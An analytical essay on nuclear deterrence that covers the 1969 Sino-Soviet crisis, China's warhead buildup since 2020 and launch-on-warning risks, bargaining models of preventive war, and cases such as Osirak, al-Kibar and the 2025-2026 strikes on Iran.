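Chinese leaders had little faith in their own nuclear deterrent. Mao had told an Australian communist in 1968 that China was, in a sense, still a non-nuclear power. China's leaders instead threatened a "people's war", a long conventional and guerrilla war against a population of 700 million. At Beijing airport on September 11, Premier Zhou Enlai warned his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Kosygin, that China would treat an attack on its nuclear bases as war and fight to the end.

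Gerson's account of Soviet thinking suggests that the threat that mattered most was China's army. Most Soviet military specialists did not expect China's missiles to survive a first strike, so they did not fear nuclear retaliation. They did fear the Chinese army, which might have reached Vladivostok or cut the Trans-Siberian Railroad. Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet diplomat who later defected, recalled that the Politburo was terrified of an invasion by millions of Chinese. By his account, the defense minister, Andrei Grechko, favored a massive nuclear attack. General Nikolai Ogarkov argued that a massive attack would mean world war and that a limited one could not defeat a country of China's size.

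There is some evidence for existential deterrence, but it consists of American guesses about Soviet reasoning. State Department analysts doubted that Moscow would attempt a disarming strike because it could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon, and American intelligence analysts reasoned similarly. Both also cited the danger of a protracted war. Even the fear of invasion may not have prevented an attack, since Gerson found no evidence that Moscow ever seriously contemplated a nuclear strike. He thinks the threats were mainly meant to get China to negotiate.

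They did that, but also frightened Chinese leaders more than Moscow probably intended. Mao left Beijing in October, afraid that the plane bringing the Soviet negotiators might carry nuclear weapons. On October 18 Defense Minister Lin Biao put China's missile force on alert without Mao's prior approval, although he insisted that only Mao could authorize a launch. His order included a type of missile that was not yet operational.

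Gerson points out that the Soviets might have detected the alert, mistaken it for preparations to launch, and struck first. In that situation, the expected-cost rule no longer protects a small force. Soviet leaders who had been threatening China as a bargaining tactic could have come to believe that waiting was dangerous, and China's missiles would still have been easy to destroy.

### Nuclear attack, invasion and lesser force

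If the existence of nuclear weapons is enough to deter, a government hardly needs to think about how many it has, where it keeps them or when it would use them. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of nuclear strategy, mocked this idea in the title of a 1988 essay, "I Exist; Therefore I Deter". People had been arguing about it since at least 1959, when Air & Space Forces Magazine reprinted an article by Wohlstetter with an introduction attacking "minimum deterrence", the view that 500 American hydrogen bombs would be enough even if the Soviets had 5,000. The magazine called this wishful thinking and complained that it appealed to people who wanted to cut defense spending. Wohlstetter himself argued more carefully that planners should count the weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could still reach their targets.

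Waltz largely accepts that standard. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* quotes him as saying force comparisons are irrelevant "if no state can launch a disarming attack with high confidence". In The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, he allows very small arsenals only if they remain "at or above the second-strike level". He and Wohlstetter disagree mainly about how hard it is to build a force that can survive a first strike. Waltz thinks it is easy, because bombs are small and a state can hide them, move them by truck and mix ten real weapons with ten dummies. China's experience counts against him, because almost five years after its first nuclear test, neither Beijing nor most Soviet specialists trusted the Chinese force to survive an attack.

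The political scientist Scott Sagan objects instead that more nuclear states mean more chances for accidents, miscalculation and organizational failures. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate unfair because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once. Waltz replies that new nuclear states have every incentive to look after their weapons and that earlier ones managed to control theirs. Lin's alert fits both positions, because he took care to restrict launch authority but did not know which of his missiles worked.

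The case for existential deterrence also depends on what the weapons are supposed to deter. It is most plausible for a large nuclear attack, because the victim would have the strongest reason to retaliate and the attacker would usually have little to gain that was worth losing a city. No nuclear-armed state has suffered such an attack, although we can't tell from Cuba or the 1969 crisis how many a small arsenal prevented.

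Waltz argues that nuclear weapons deter invasion because a state defending its own territory normally has more resolve than its attacker. A state that could quickly lose a conventional war also has an obvious reason to use its nuclear weapons. This argument seems reasonable when the attacker is trying to conquer the whole country, but it is much weaker for disputed land, as Waltz acknowledges. He quotes Steven J. Rosen, who found it hard to imagine Israel committing national suicide to hold on to places such as Hebron.

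The argument is weakest for lesser uses of force. China started the 1969 fighting with the Soviet Union, a nuclear superpower, and Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers in an ambush that August, although Waltz wrote that nuclear weapons had made the two countries cautious with each other. Narang's comparison of regional nuclear powers likewise suggests that merely having a small arsenal does little to deter conventional conflict. China's arsenal also didn't protect it from coercion, although Moscow gained little more than talks that dragged on for decades.

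### Conditions for deterring with a few weapons

The attacker has to believe that some weapons might survive and reach a city. Decoys and secrecy can encourage that belief, but it has to outweigh the attacker's confidence in its own plan. For safety, Waltz adds that the force must be able to survive without firing early on what may be a false alarm, and that nobody should be able to set it off by accident or without authority.

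For deterrence to work, the stronger state also has to feel reasonably safe if it waits. The weaker state can make it feel less safe by threatening to fire first, or by preparing its missiles in a way that looks like the start of an attack. The stronger state can also bring this on itself by making threats that drive the weaker one to such preparations.

The attack also has to be serious enough that nuclear retaliation is believable. It is unclear whether a limited conventional attack on the weapons themselves would be. The CIA judged that a conventional air strike on China's nuclear sites was the most attractive of Moscow's military options in 1969. After such a strike, China would have had to decide whether to fire any surviving missiles at a much stronger nuclear power that had not yet used nuclear weapons.

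## China's nuclear buildup since 2020

China remained exposed to a disarming strike for decades after 1969, and its leaders seem to have found this tolerable. China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and still had only a little over 200 warheads in 2020. Beijing promised from the beginning never to use nuclear weapons first. It stored nearly all of its warheads apart from the missiles, under the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. This made an accident or an unauthorized launch unlikely, but China would have needed time to prepare any retaliation. As Ellis (2025) notes in *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China*, the posture looked consistent with a purely defensive strategy.

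The US Defense Intelligence Agency repeatedly overestimated how fast China's arsenal would grow. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the agency projected in 1984 that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected that China would have over 460 by 2020, more than twice the actual number.

Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, uses Chinese sources to argue that the size of China's nuclear force has always depended on which country its leaders saw as their main adversary. The leaders built the 1980s force against the Soviet Union and eventually judged it sufficient. If Zhang is right, the recent growth is the same strategy applied to the United States, which is much better at finding and destroying missiles than the Soviet Union was.

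### The size of the buildup

The Pentagon reports to Congress on China's military every year. Its estimates changed quickly after 2020:

| Report | Estimated warheads | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Low 200s | Double within ten years |
| 2022 | More than 400 | About 1,500 by 2035 |
| 2023 | More than 500 | More than 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2024 | More than 600 | More than 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2025 | Low 600s | More than 1,000 by 2030 |

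This time the projection was too low, because the stockpile roughly tripled in four years. The later projections seem to extend the growth of 2019 to 2023 in a straight line, but growth has since slowed. In *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the US Department of Defense reported that warhead production had slowed in 2024 but did not explain why. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* cites an estimate by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that China added only about 20 warheads in 2025. China would have to add 75 to 95 a year to grow from 620 at the start of 2026 to 1,000 in 2030.

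Kristensen and colleagues' estimate of 620 warheads is only partly independent of the Pentagon's "low 600s". They could reproduce the Pentagon's number from the forces they can observe only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. Without those warheads, the total is about 460. They assume that China has produced many warheads for missiles it is still deploying, which is plausible but hard to check from outside. They also warn that government and private analysts can end up repeating each other's estimates.

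Some analysts think the official figures are much too low. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, finds it absurd that warhead production would slow while China was filling silos and expanding its warhead factories. Schneider, a former Pentagon official, suspects Chinese disinformation or bias within the American bureaucracy, but offers no direct evidence of either. China could have filled the silos with missiles whose warheads it had made earlier, or with missiles that don't have warheads yet, so loaded silos are weak evidence of how many warheads it produced that year.

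### How the new forces could survive

China has been building 320 silos in three northern deserts since March 2020, and another 30 in mountains farther south and east. The 320 are for solid-fuel missiles, which crews can launch quickly. These silos are about three kilometers apart, too far for one warhead to destroy two. Aiming two warheads at each would take 640 warheads, more than 40 percent of the 1,550 that the United States could deploy under its last arms control treaty with Russia.

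But an attacker knows where the silos are, and in the simulated strikes described earlier, hardly any of their missiles survived. The silos are therefore most useful to China if the United States can't spare the warheads to attack them, or if China fires the missiles before the warheads arrive.

Mobile missiles are more likely to survive an attack than missiles in silos. China now has roughly 130 truck-mounted launchers for intercontinental missiles, compared with about 25 in Glaser and Fetter's 2016 count. The newer DF-31AG launcher handles rough ground better than its predecessor, which gives its crews more places to hide. The DF-41 can probably carry up to three warheads, so each missile that survives could do more damage. Putting several warheads on a silo missile helps survival less, because it makes a target in a known place more valuable to the attacker.

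China has six missile submarines with twelve launch tubes each. Their older JL-2 missile could not reach the continental United States from Chinese waters. The newer JL-3 has a range of roughly 10,000 kilometers, enough to hit the northwestern states from waters off northern China. A submarine could therefore stay in a protected area near home, where its noise would matter less. But it would first have to sail north from its base in the South China Sea, which is too far from those states even for the JL-3.

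China does not always have a ballistic missile submarine at sea. The Pentagon describes the patrols as "near-continuous", but Kristensen and colleagues found all six boats in port or at the shipyard in satellite images from March 8, 2026.

China has also dug tunnels at two of the silo fields, possibly to store warheads. Keeping warheads nearby would shorten the time needed to mount them on missiles in a crisis. In a national report of April 2026, the Chinese government described raising the alert level under a nuclear threat as a way to deter the enemy. Raising the alert level carries the same risk as Lin Biao's alert in 1969.

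### Launch on warning

The silos would be much more useful if China could fire their missiles while the attacking warheads were still in flight. According to the US Department of Defense, China is working toward this capability, which it calls "early warning counterstrike". China had probably put five early-warning satellites into orbit by early 2025. The satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of its launch and alert a command center within three or four minutes. Large ground radars can then confirm the attack. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so Chinese leaders might have more than twenty minutes to decide and act. They would have much less time if the missile were fired from a nearby submarine.

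In December 2024 China launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training center. The Pentagon takes this as practice for an early warning counterstrike. Kristensen and colleagues point out that China could want satellites and fast-firing silos without planning to launch on warning, for example to disperse its forces sooner. To launch on warning, China would also need warheads on its missiles, and the Stockholm institute estimates that it has deployed only about 34. President Xi Jinping has recently removed several commanders of the missile force for corruption, which makes him less likely to let the force hold many warheads in peacetime. For now, China could probably launch on warning on a large scale only in a crisis.

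That is also when a false alarm would be most dangerous. Suppose the warning system gives a false alarm once every ten years on average. In an ordinary month, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a real attack, only about 1 percent of alarms would be real, and leaders would have good reason to wait. If the chance rose to 5 percent in a crisis month, about 86 percent of alarms would be real. Leaders would be far more inclined to fire, even though about one alarm in seven would still be false.

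Launching on warning is also hard to reconcile with the no-first-use pledge, because if the warning were wrong, China would have started a nuclear war while believing it was retaliating.

### Explanations of the buildup

*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the State Council Information Office, renews China's no-first-use pledge "at any time and under any circumstances" and denies that China is taking part in any arms race. According to the paper, China keeps its nuclear forces "at the minimum level required for national security" while improving their early warning, survivability, speed of response and ability to penetrate defenses. Beijing also blames an unnamed country, plainly the United States, for seeking absolute superiority through missile defenses and missiles based near China.

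Liang (2026) observes in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* that Beijing still does not acknowledge the buildup or explain its logic. Beijing has also never defined the minimum, so an arsenal of almost any size could qualify.

**Fear of an American attack.** *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (Hiim, Fravel and Trøan, 2023) draws on Chinese-language debates about nuclear strategy. In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, and this one is "entangled" because it involves both conventional and nuclear forces. Chinese strategists have become more afraid that the United States would use a few nuclear weapons in a conventional war, because the region's conventional balance has shifted and the United States has developed lower-yield nuclear weapons. A larger Chinese force that could survive an attack might discourage this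 by making American leaders less confident that such a war would stay limited.

China built its silo fields out of range of American conventional cruise missiles, which suggests that it worries about conventional as well as nuclear attacks on its missiles. Chinese officials have privately told foreigners in the past that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if someone attacks its nuclear forces with conventional ones. These private warnings partly answer the question left open by the 1969 crisis, but they also weaken China's public pledge.

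Missile defense increases the number of warheads China needs to have left after a first strike. If 20 warheads survived and American defenses stopped 80 percent of them, four would get through. China would need 100 surviving warheads to land 20. Beijing objects especially to Golden Dome, the planned American global missile defense system, and China's State Council Information Office links it with the deployment of weapons in space. CEPA, a think tank that works on European security, considers American decisions such as the one to build Golden Dome the main influence on China's nuclear posture.

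China started digging the silos years before the Trump administration planned Golden Dome, so Golden Dome can't explain why the buildup began, though it may be a reason for China to continue. Earlier American defenses could have contributed to the original decision, even though Washington did not intend them to stop Chinese missiles. In 2021 China tested a weapon that flew about 40,000 kilometers around the world and came close to striking its target. Such a weapon is mainly useful for getting around defenses.

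**Status and political leverage.** *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao, 2024) distinguishes political motives from technical ones such as survivability. China may want a larger arsenal partly to make Washington accept that it has to live with China as a great power. Zhao notes that Chinese officials increasingly want to stabilize the political relationship with the United States before discussing nuclear weapons. A government that cared only about its missiles' survival might be more eager to trade limits on its arsenal for limits on American defenses. But it might also refuse to talk because secrecy protects a weaker force, so China's refusal is not strong evidence for either motive.

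The US Department of Defense believes that Beijing increasingly wants its nuclear weapons to keep the United States out of a conventional war, especially one over Taiwan. The best evidence is in China's regional forces. China has about 300 launchers for the DF-26, an accurate missile that can reach Guam and carry a conventional or nuclear warhead. It has perhaps 100 nuclear warheads for these launchers. The Pentagon also thinks China is probably seeking warheads with yields below 10 kilotons. These would add little to China's ability to retaliate against American cities but could be useful in a limited nuclear exchange in the Pacific. But CEPA finds no substantial evidence that Beijing will make nuclear weapons its main means of coercion in a conventional conflict, as Russia has.

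Schneider quotes Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, as saying in February 2026 that China might reach nuclear parity with the United States within four or five years. The United States has about 1,800 deployed warheads and 3,700 in its military stockpile. Even if China deployed every warhead it owns, it would have to add about 240 a year, more than twice its fastest reported rate, to match the number of deployed US warheads in five years.

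Some American officers prefer to measure parity by the readiness and quality of forces rather than by their numbers. China is even further behind by that measure, because it keeps warheads in storage and its submarines are noisy.

The Heritage Foundation's *Advantage Over Parity* (2024) predicts that China will seek superiority, because rising powers have historically accepted parity only when they could not do better. It also argues that Beijing is unlikely to shut down production lines making 100 warheads a year. But China was content with a small arsenal for decades while the superpowers had thousands of warheads, which weakens the argument. The production slowdown, if it is real, also weakens it.

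Heritage also cites a study by David Logan and Phillip Saunders that compares six explanations for the buildup: secure retaliation, a nuclear shield, great-power status, regional deterrence, bureaucratic politics and superiority. A nuclear shield is a force that blocks American nuclear threats while China fights a conventional war. Logan and Saunders think that secure retaliation and a shield explain the buildup best, and that status is becoming more important.

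This seems about right, but it doesn't settle whether the buildup is defensive. Missiles that would survive an American first strike protect China from nuclear blackmail, but they also make it safer for China to attack Taiwan. Beijing could want them for either reason, and American planners can't tell which from the missiles themselves.

### The years of transition

An exposed state that starts to rearm may tempt its rival to attack before the buildup is complete. The United States did not attack China's new silo fields, although private analysts publicly identified them in 2021, when most of the silos were years from completion.

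China's older missiles probably made it easy for the United States to decide against bombing the silo construction sites. Bombing them would have left the older missiles intact, so the United States would have risked nuclear retaliation to destroy empty silos. Attacking the older missiles as well would have meant attempting a disarming strike that American planners could not be confident would succeed. There is no public sign that Washington seriously considered an attack, so the absence of one is weak evidence that the older missiles deterred it.

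The transition has not produced a nuclear crisis either, although relations have worsened in some respects. China suspended arms control consultations with the United States in April 2024. That September it fired an unarmed intercontinental missile into the Pacific for the first time since 1980, but notified Washington beforehand. In February 2026 an American official accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test in June 2020, which China denied. The international monitoring organization had detected two small seismic events near the Chinese test site on the day of the alleged test, but could not determine their cause.

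A severe crisis could still go badly, particularly because the United States might mistake the launch of a conventionally armed DF-26 missile for a nuclear attack. No confrontation has yet tested how either government would behave with the new forces in place.

The United States has responded more slowly than the rhetoric suggests. New START, the treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on February 5, 2026. The United States could then have loaded more warheads onto its missiles and assigned them to the Chinese silos. By July, according to Schneider, it had taken no steps to deploy more nuclear weapons. It had put more money into replacing old systems and arranged to expand production capacity for the B-21 bomber by 25 percent. Pentagon officials began exploring options for more launchers and warheads in 2024, so this restraint may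 not last.

President Trump has also tried diplomacy. He met Xi and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen in November 2026, and the three governments agreed to hold nuclear talks, as Qatar Day reported in *Trump Says China Expanding Nuclear Arsenal at Rapid Pace* (2026). China has never accepted a limit on the size of its arsenal. Officially, it says the countries with the largest arsenals should make deep cuts first.

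### Conditions for building out of exposure

China could build its new silos in relative safety because it already had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A state without them would not have had this protection during construction.

China also had the material to expand quickly. It seems to have stopped making weapons plutonium decades ago, but its stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium were large enough to double the arsenal and perhaps reach about 1,000 warheads. Going far beyond that would require producing more material. The reactors that could supply the plutonium are behind schedule, and China insists that they are for civilian use.

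More weapons reduce a state's exposure only if its rival does not improve its own forces as fast. The United States could add warheads, interceptors or better sensors, and Chinese researchers worry a great deal about the sensors. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation of more than 100 recent Chinese studies, in which some military researchers doubt that China's arsenal would survive an American strike guided by artificial intelligence. The investigation does not show that the United States can already find hidden or mobile missiles this way, and it includes no official statement from Beijing. But if China's leaders share the fear, they may be less willing to accept limits, even with three times as many warheads as they had in 2020.

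## Attacks on nuclear programs that cannot yet retaliate

A state working on its first nuclear weapon lacks the protection that China's older missiles gave its new silos. Its reactors and enrichment plants take years to build and are hard to move, and it cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons until it finishes one. Its rivals know that this will change, so they may prefer to launch a *preventive attack* now, even if they see no imminent threat.

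### The commitment problem

War is destructive, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) explains why they may still fail if one of them is getting stronger. The rising state would promise not to exploit its future strength, since the promise might prevent an attack now. But nobody can enforce the promise, and the rival can foresee that a stronger state will have good reason to demand more. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, and it can cause a war even if neither state misjudges the other.

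In his model, state A is rising and state B is declining. In each period they divide something worth 1 unit, such as influence over a region. A demands a share, and B either accepts or fights a war whose winner takes everything from then on. B attacks in the first period if:

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

- p₁ is A's chance of winning a war now.
- p₂ is A's chance of winning from the next period on, and is higher than p₁.
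- c is B's cost of fighting.
- δ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of next period's benefits relative to the same benefits now.

The condition comes from comparing the best peace B can get with a war now. In the first period, A can offer B at most the whole unit. From the second period on, A will demand p₂ + c(1 − δ), the most B will accept. Suppose A's chance of winning is about to rise from 20 to 50 percent, δ is 0.9 and a war would cost B 2 units. The best peace is then worth 3.7 units to B and a war now is worth 6, so B attacks.

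Fearon's version makes war look rather too attractive to B, because B suffers the losses from war once but keeps the gains forever. Powell (2006) assumes that fighting permanently destroys a fraction d of whatever the states are dividing. If both states are patient, B then attacks when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in A's chance of winning. If war destroys a tenth of what they are dividing, a rise of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys a quarter, the rise must exceed 33 points, and if it destroys half, B never attacks. The rise also has to be fast, because states can adjust their bargain to a slow one. Acquiring a first nuclear weapon may shift power about as suddenly as any military technology can.

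Fearon points out that a declining state may attack because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear being attacked. For example, a government that doesn't expect its rival to use a nuclear weapon might still bomb the rival's reactor, simply because a nuclear-armed rival could support its allies more boldly.

These models assume that states know how much power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops that assumption and makes states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this version, but less often than the earlier models predict.

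A raid on a nuclear plant also differs from the war in the models because it usually delays the bomb without permanently settling anything. If living with a nuclear-armed rival would do a state 10 units of harm a year, a raid that does it 25 units of harm, including any from retaliation, is worthwhile if it delays the bomb by three years but not if it delays it by two. If the raid makes the victim more determined, it could even bring the bomb sooner.

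### Attacking without good evidence

Fearon and Powell take the rise in power as given, but building nuclear weapons is a choice. In the model from *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014), a state considers arming only if the military advantage it expects is worth more than the cost of the program. If its rival can observe this decision perfectly, there is no war, because the threat of a preventive attack deters the state from arming. If the rival can't observe it, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal the finished weapon. The rival knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

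A simplified version of the argument shows how often such attacks would be mistakes. Suppose the rival has found no sign of a weapons program. If it always attacked, the other state would gain nothing by arming, so there would be no program to attack. If it never attacked, the other state could arm safely in secret. In equilibrium, the rival attacks some of the time, and the other state arms just often enough to make an attack barely worthwhile. Let C be the rival's loss from attacking and L the loss an attack prevents if the target is arming. The chance that the target is arming is then C/L. If C is a tenth of L, nine in ten of these attacks hit states that aren't arming. Because the rival doesn't always attack, some states that are arming escape.

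In this model, mistaken attacks are more common when governments have less to lose by attacking, because they need less suspicion to think an attack worthwhile.

The United States has both underestimated and overestimated Iraq's nuclear program. When the 1991 Gulf War began, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, and UN inspectors later found more than twenty. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because of a nuclear program that no longer existed.

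### How often states have attacked

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010) collects the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* (Fuhrmann) counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted such facilities. Some of these attacks, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, took place in wars already under way, so they are weaker evidence about the decision to start a war.

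Three things made states more likely to attack nuclear programs or consider doing so: a history of violent conflict with the target, a highly autocratic target government, and conflicting foreign policy interests. Fuhrmann and Kreps estimated the coefficient for violent conflict at 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. Other researchers reproduced this estimate in 2020 using the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but doesn't test the judgments about what counts as "seriously considered".

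Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor international condemnation deterred states from attacking. Governments would accept serious consequences if they felt threatened enough. There have been so few attacks, however, that a moderate deterrent effect from the threat of retaliation is hard to rule out. That threat may matter most after a government has planned an attack but before it gives the order, and the individual cases are better evidence on this than the statistics.

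### China, 1963–64

*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct American plans against China's nuclear program. Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing it or sending in covert paramilitary teams. According to the National Security Archive (2001), where both historians worked, Kennedy's aides and CIA officials discussed preventive action with senior Taiwanese officials.

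In July 1963 Kennedy also told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would take or accept action against the Chinese program. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind. Khrushchev showed no interest.

In a study from October 1963, State Department analysts argued that China's bomb would change little. They granted that it would have "direct military value" to China as a deterrent against attack on its territory, as the National Security Archive notes. But they wrote that even intercontinental missiles would not "eliminate this basic asymmetry" between China and the United States, as quoted in The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). They expected the same problems as before, mainly border wars, military probes and Chinese support for revolutions. In Powell's terms, they thought Δ was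 small. The article's title overstates the study's effect, since Kennedy never decided to attack, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk received the study favorably.

In September 1964 President Johnson and his senior advisers decided to let China test a bomb rather than attack its facilities without provocation. China tested one a month later. American intelligence had expected a plutonium bomb and doubted that China would have enough plutonium that year. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant that analysts had seen but did not think was producing yet. An attack on the suspected plutonium sites could therefore have missed the uranium for the first bomb.

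### Kahuta in the 1980s

In the early 1980s, the Indian air force studied an attack on Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad, and several later accounts claim that Israel offered to help. Most of the evidence comes from journalists and retired officials, so it is unclear how close Indira Gandhi's government came to ordering an attack.

Pakistan had no nuclear weapon at first, but it had aircraft that could reach Indian nuclear facilities. By some accounts, a Pakistani official warned an Indian nuclear scientist that Pakistan would answer a raid on Kahuta by bombing Trombay, India's main nuclear research center. Trombay is on the edge of Bombay, which then had more than eight million people, and bombing the reactors there could have spread radioactive material over the city. India also had to expect a wider war. A raid would only have delayed Pakistan's program, for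 an uncertain length of time, because Pakistan could make new centrifuges and install them elsewhere.

In December 1988, India and Pakistan signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations. No court could enforce it, but each side had facilities the other could hit. By then Pakistan could probably have assembled a nuclear weapon anyway.

### Osirak and al-Kibar

Israel faced much less danger when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, on June 7, 1981. The reactor was a single large building at a known location, and Iraq was fighting Iran and could do little to retaliate. Israel also had a reason to hurry, since bombing the reactor after Iraq had started it could have spread radioactivity.

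For years many people treated the Osirak raid as the model of a successful preventive attack. They argued that if Iraq had kept the reactor, Saddam Hussein might have had a bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) found that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also prompted it to start a covert weapons program. The program was grossly inefficient, yet ten years after the raid Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability.

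The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* summarizes her evidence that the earlier program was drifting and had inconsistent political support. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons. France supplied the fuel and could have cut it off if Iraq had been caught cheating.

The dispute is about what Iraq would have done without the raid. Its program might have continued to lack direction and stayed civilian, or Saddam might have grown desperate during the war with Iran and revived it. The Iraqi evidence favors the critics, though not decisively. It does show that Israel gained less time than it seemed to in 1981, and that Iraq's later work was much harder to detect. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns of this kind of outcome, saying that an attack can drive a program underground and give the attacker a false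 sense of security.

Syria's reactor at al-Kibar is a better case for prevention. In 2007 Israel obtained photographs of the building's interior, which closely resembled that of a North Korean reactor. President George W. Bush declined to bomb the Syrian reactor because American intelligence had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons program. Analysts had not found the plant that Syria would need to extract plutonium from the reactor's fuel. Israel destroyed the reactor on September 6, before Syria had started it.

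Israel then said nothing in public, which allowed President Bashar al-Assad to deny that the reactor had existed and spared him pressure to retaliate. He didn't retaliate, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor. The raid wasn't the only obstacle to rebuilding, since the project had depended heavily on North Korean help and Syria was in a civil war from 2011.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

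Iran's nuclear program was far larger than Iraq's or Syria's, with trained scientists, several sites and an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Only the United States had conventional bombs with a reasonable chance of reaching that plant. But in 2024 Israel badly weakened Iran's air defenses and Hezbollah, an Iranian ally whose rockets had long been part of Iran's threat to retaliate.

Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people, and attacked an American base in Qatar after giving warning. This retaliation was serious, but the threat of it was evidently not enough to deter either attacker.

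The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Early official estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear program differed. A leaked American intelligence assessment put it at a few months, while the Pentagon later put it at one to two years.

Both estimates were uncertain because nobody outside Iran could account for its enriched uranium. Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from the 90 percent typical of weapons. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Inspectors should normally check such material every month. *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the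 agency could not say how much there was or where it was. Satellite pictures showed regular vehicle traffic at a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched material, but they did not show what the vehicles carried.

Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, the day the bombing began. Reuters reported that in November 2026 the agency still didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

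American and Iranian negotiators failed to reach a deal in Geneva on February 26, 2026. The United States went to war with Iran within days, about eight months after the first campaign. President Trump said he had to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Most experts thought Iran was years away from one, according to Bloomberg's *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026). Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, wrote in testimony that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since the first strikes. In October Grossi told the UN Security Council that the IAEA had seen no repair work at any of the damaged facilities.

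That evidence counts against the claim that Iran was racing to rebuild, but it doesn't rule out a small plant somewhere else. The 2025 strikes destroyed machines but also ended inspections at the bombed sites, so the attackers knew less about the remaining program than before. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state is most tempted to attack without conclusive evidence in this situation. As of late October 2026, Trump was weighing further strikes.

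Secretary of State Marco Rubio also justified the 2026 war by saying that Iran was building up missiles and drones as a conventional "shield" around its nuclear program. If that was the administration's real thinking, it attacked before the shield was complete partly because it expected Iran to be able to retaliate more strongly later.

### How an unarmed program can survive

The threat of non-nuclear retaliation can help deter an attack on a state without nuclear weapons if it endangers something the attacker values highly and can't protect. Pakistan could threaten India's nuclear complex at Trombay, and North Korea already had artillery within range of Seoul when the United States planned a strike on its Yongbyon reactor in 1994. Iran's missiles were a weaker deterrent because Israel could intercept many of them and destroy launchers on the ground.

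Hiding and dispersing a state's nuclear program makes an attack less useful by shortening the delay it would cause. It can also convince a rival that the state has something to hide. Dispersal is therefore safest for a state whose rival already doubts that a raid would achieve much, as American officials did in China's case.

A state can instead try to make its restraint believable. Fearon notes that a rising state may avoid an attack by giving away some of the sources of its future strength. For Iran, this could mean sending its enriched uranium abroad. Iranian officials have refused, and Trump has said no nuclear deal is needed, according to International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026).

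The attacker has a commitment problem too, because it can't guarantee it will leave a disarmed state alone. Libya gave up its nuclear program in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government. A state in Iran's position has to weigh that example against the danger of keeping its uranium.

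## Deterrence with hidden or unassembled weapons

A government has to be more cautious about attacking a rival that it suspects has already built a bomb than one that it is sure has not. India and Pakistan relied on this suspicion until they tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Israel still does.

### Opacity, recessed deterrence and non-weaponized deterrence

Writers often use these three terms interchangeably. Avner Cohen and Benjamin Frankel defined opacity around 1990. An opaque nuclear state has the bomb, or is very close to having it, and other governments believe this. But it doesn't test a weapon, denies having one, makes no open nuclear threats and publishes no doctrine. Opacity therefore concerns what a state admits, and an opaque state's weapons could be fully assembled and ready to use.

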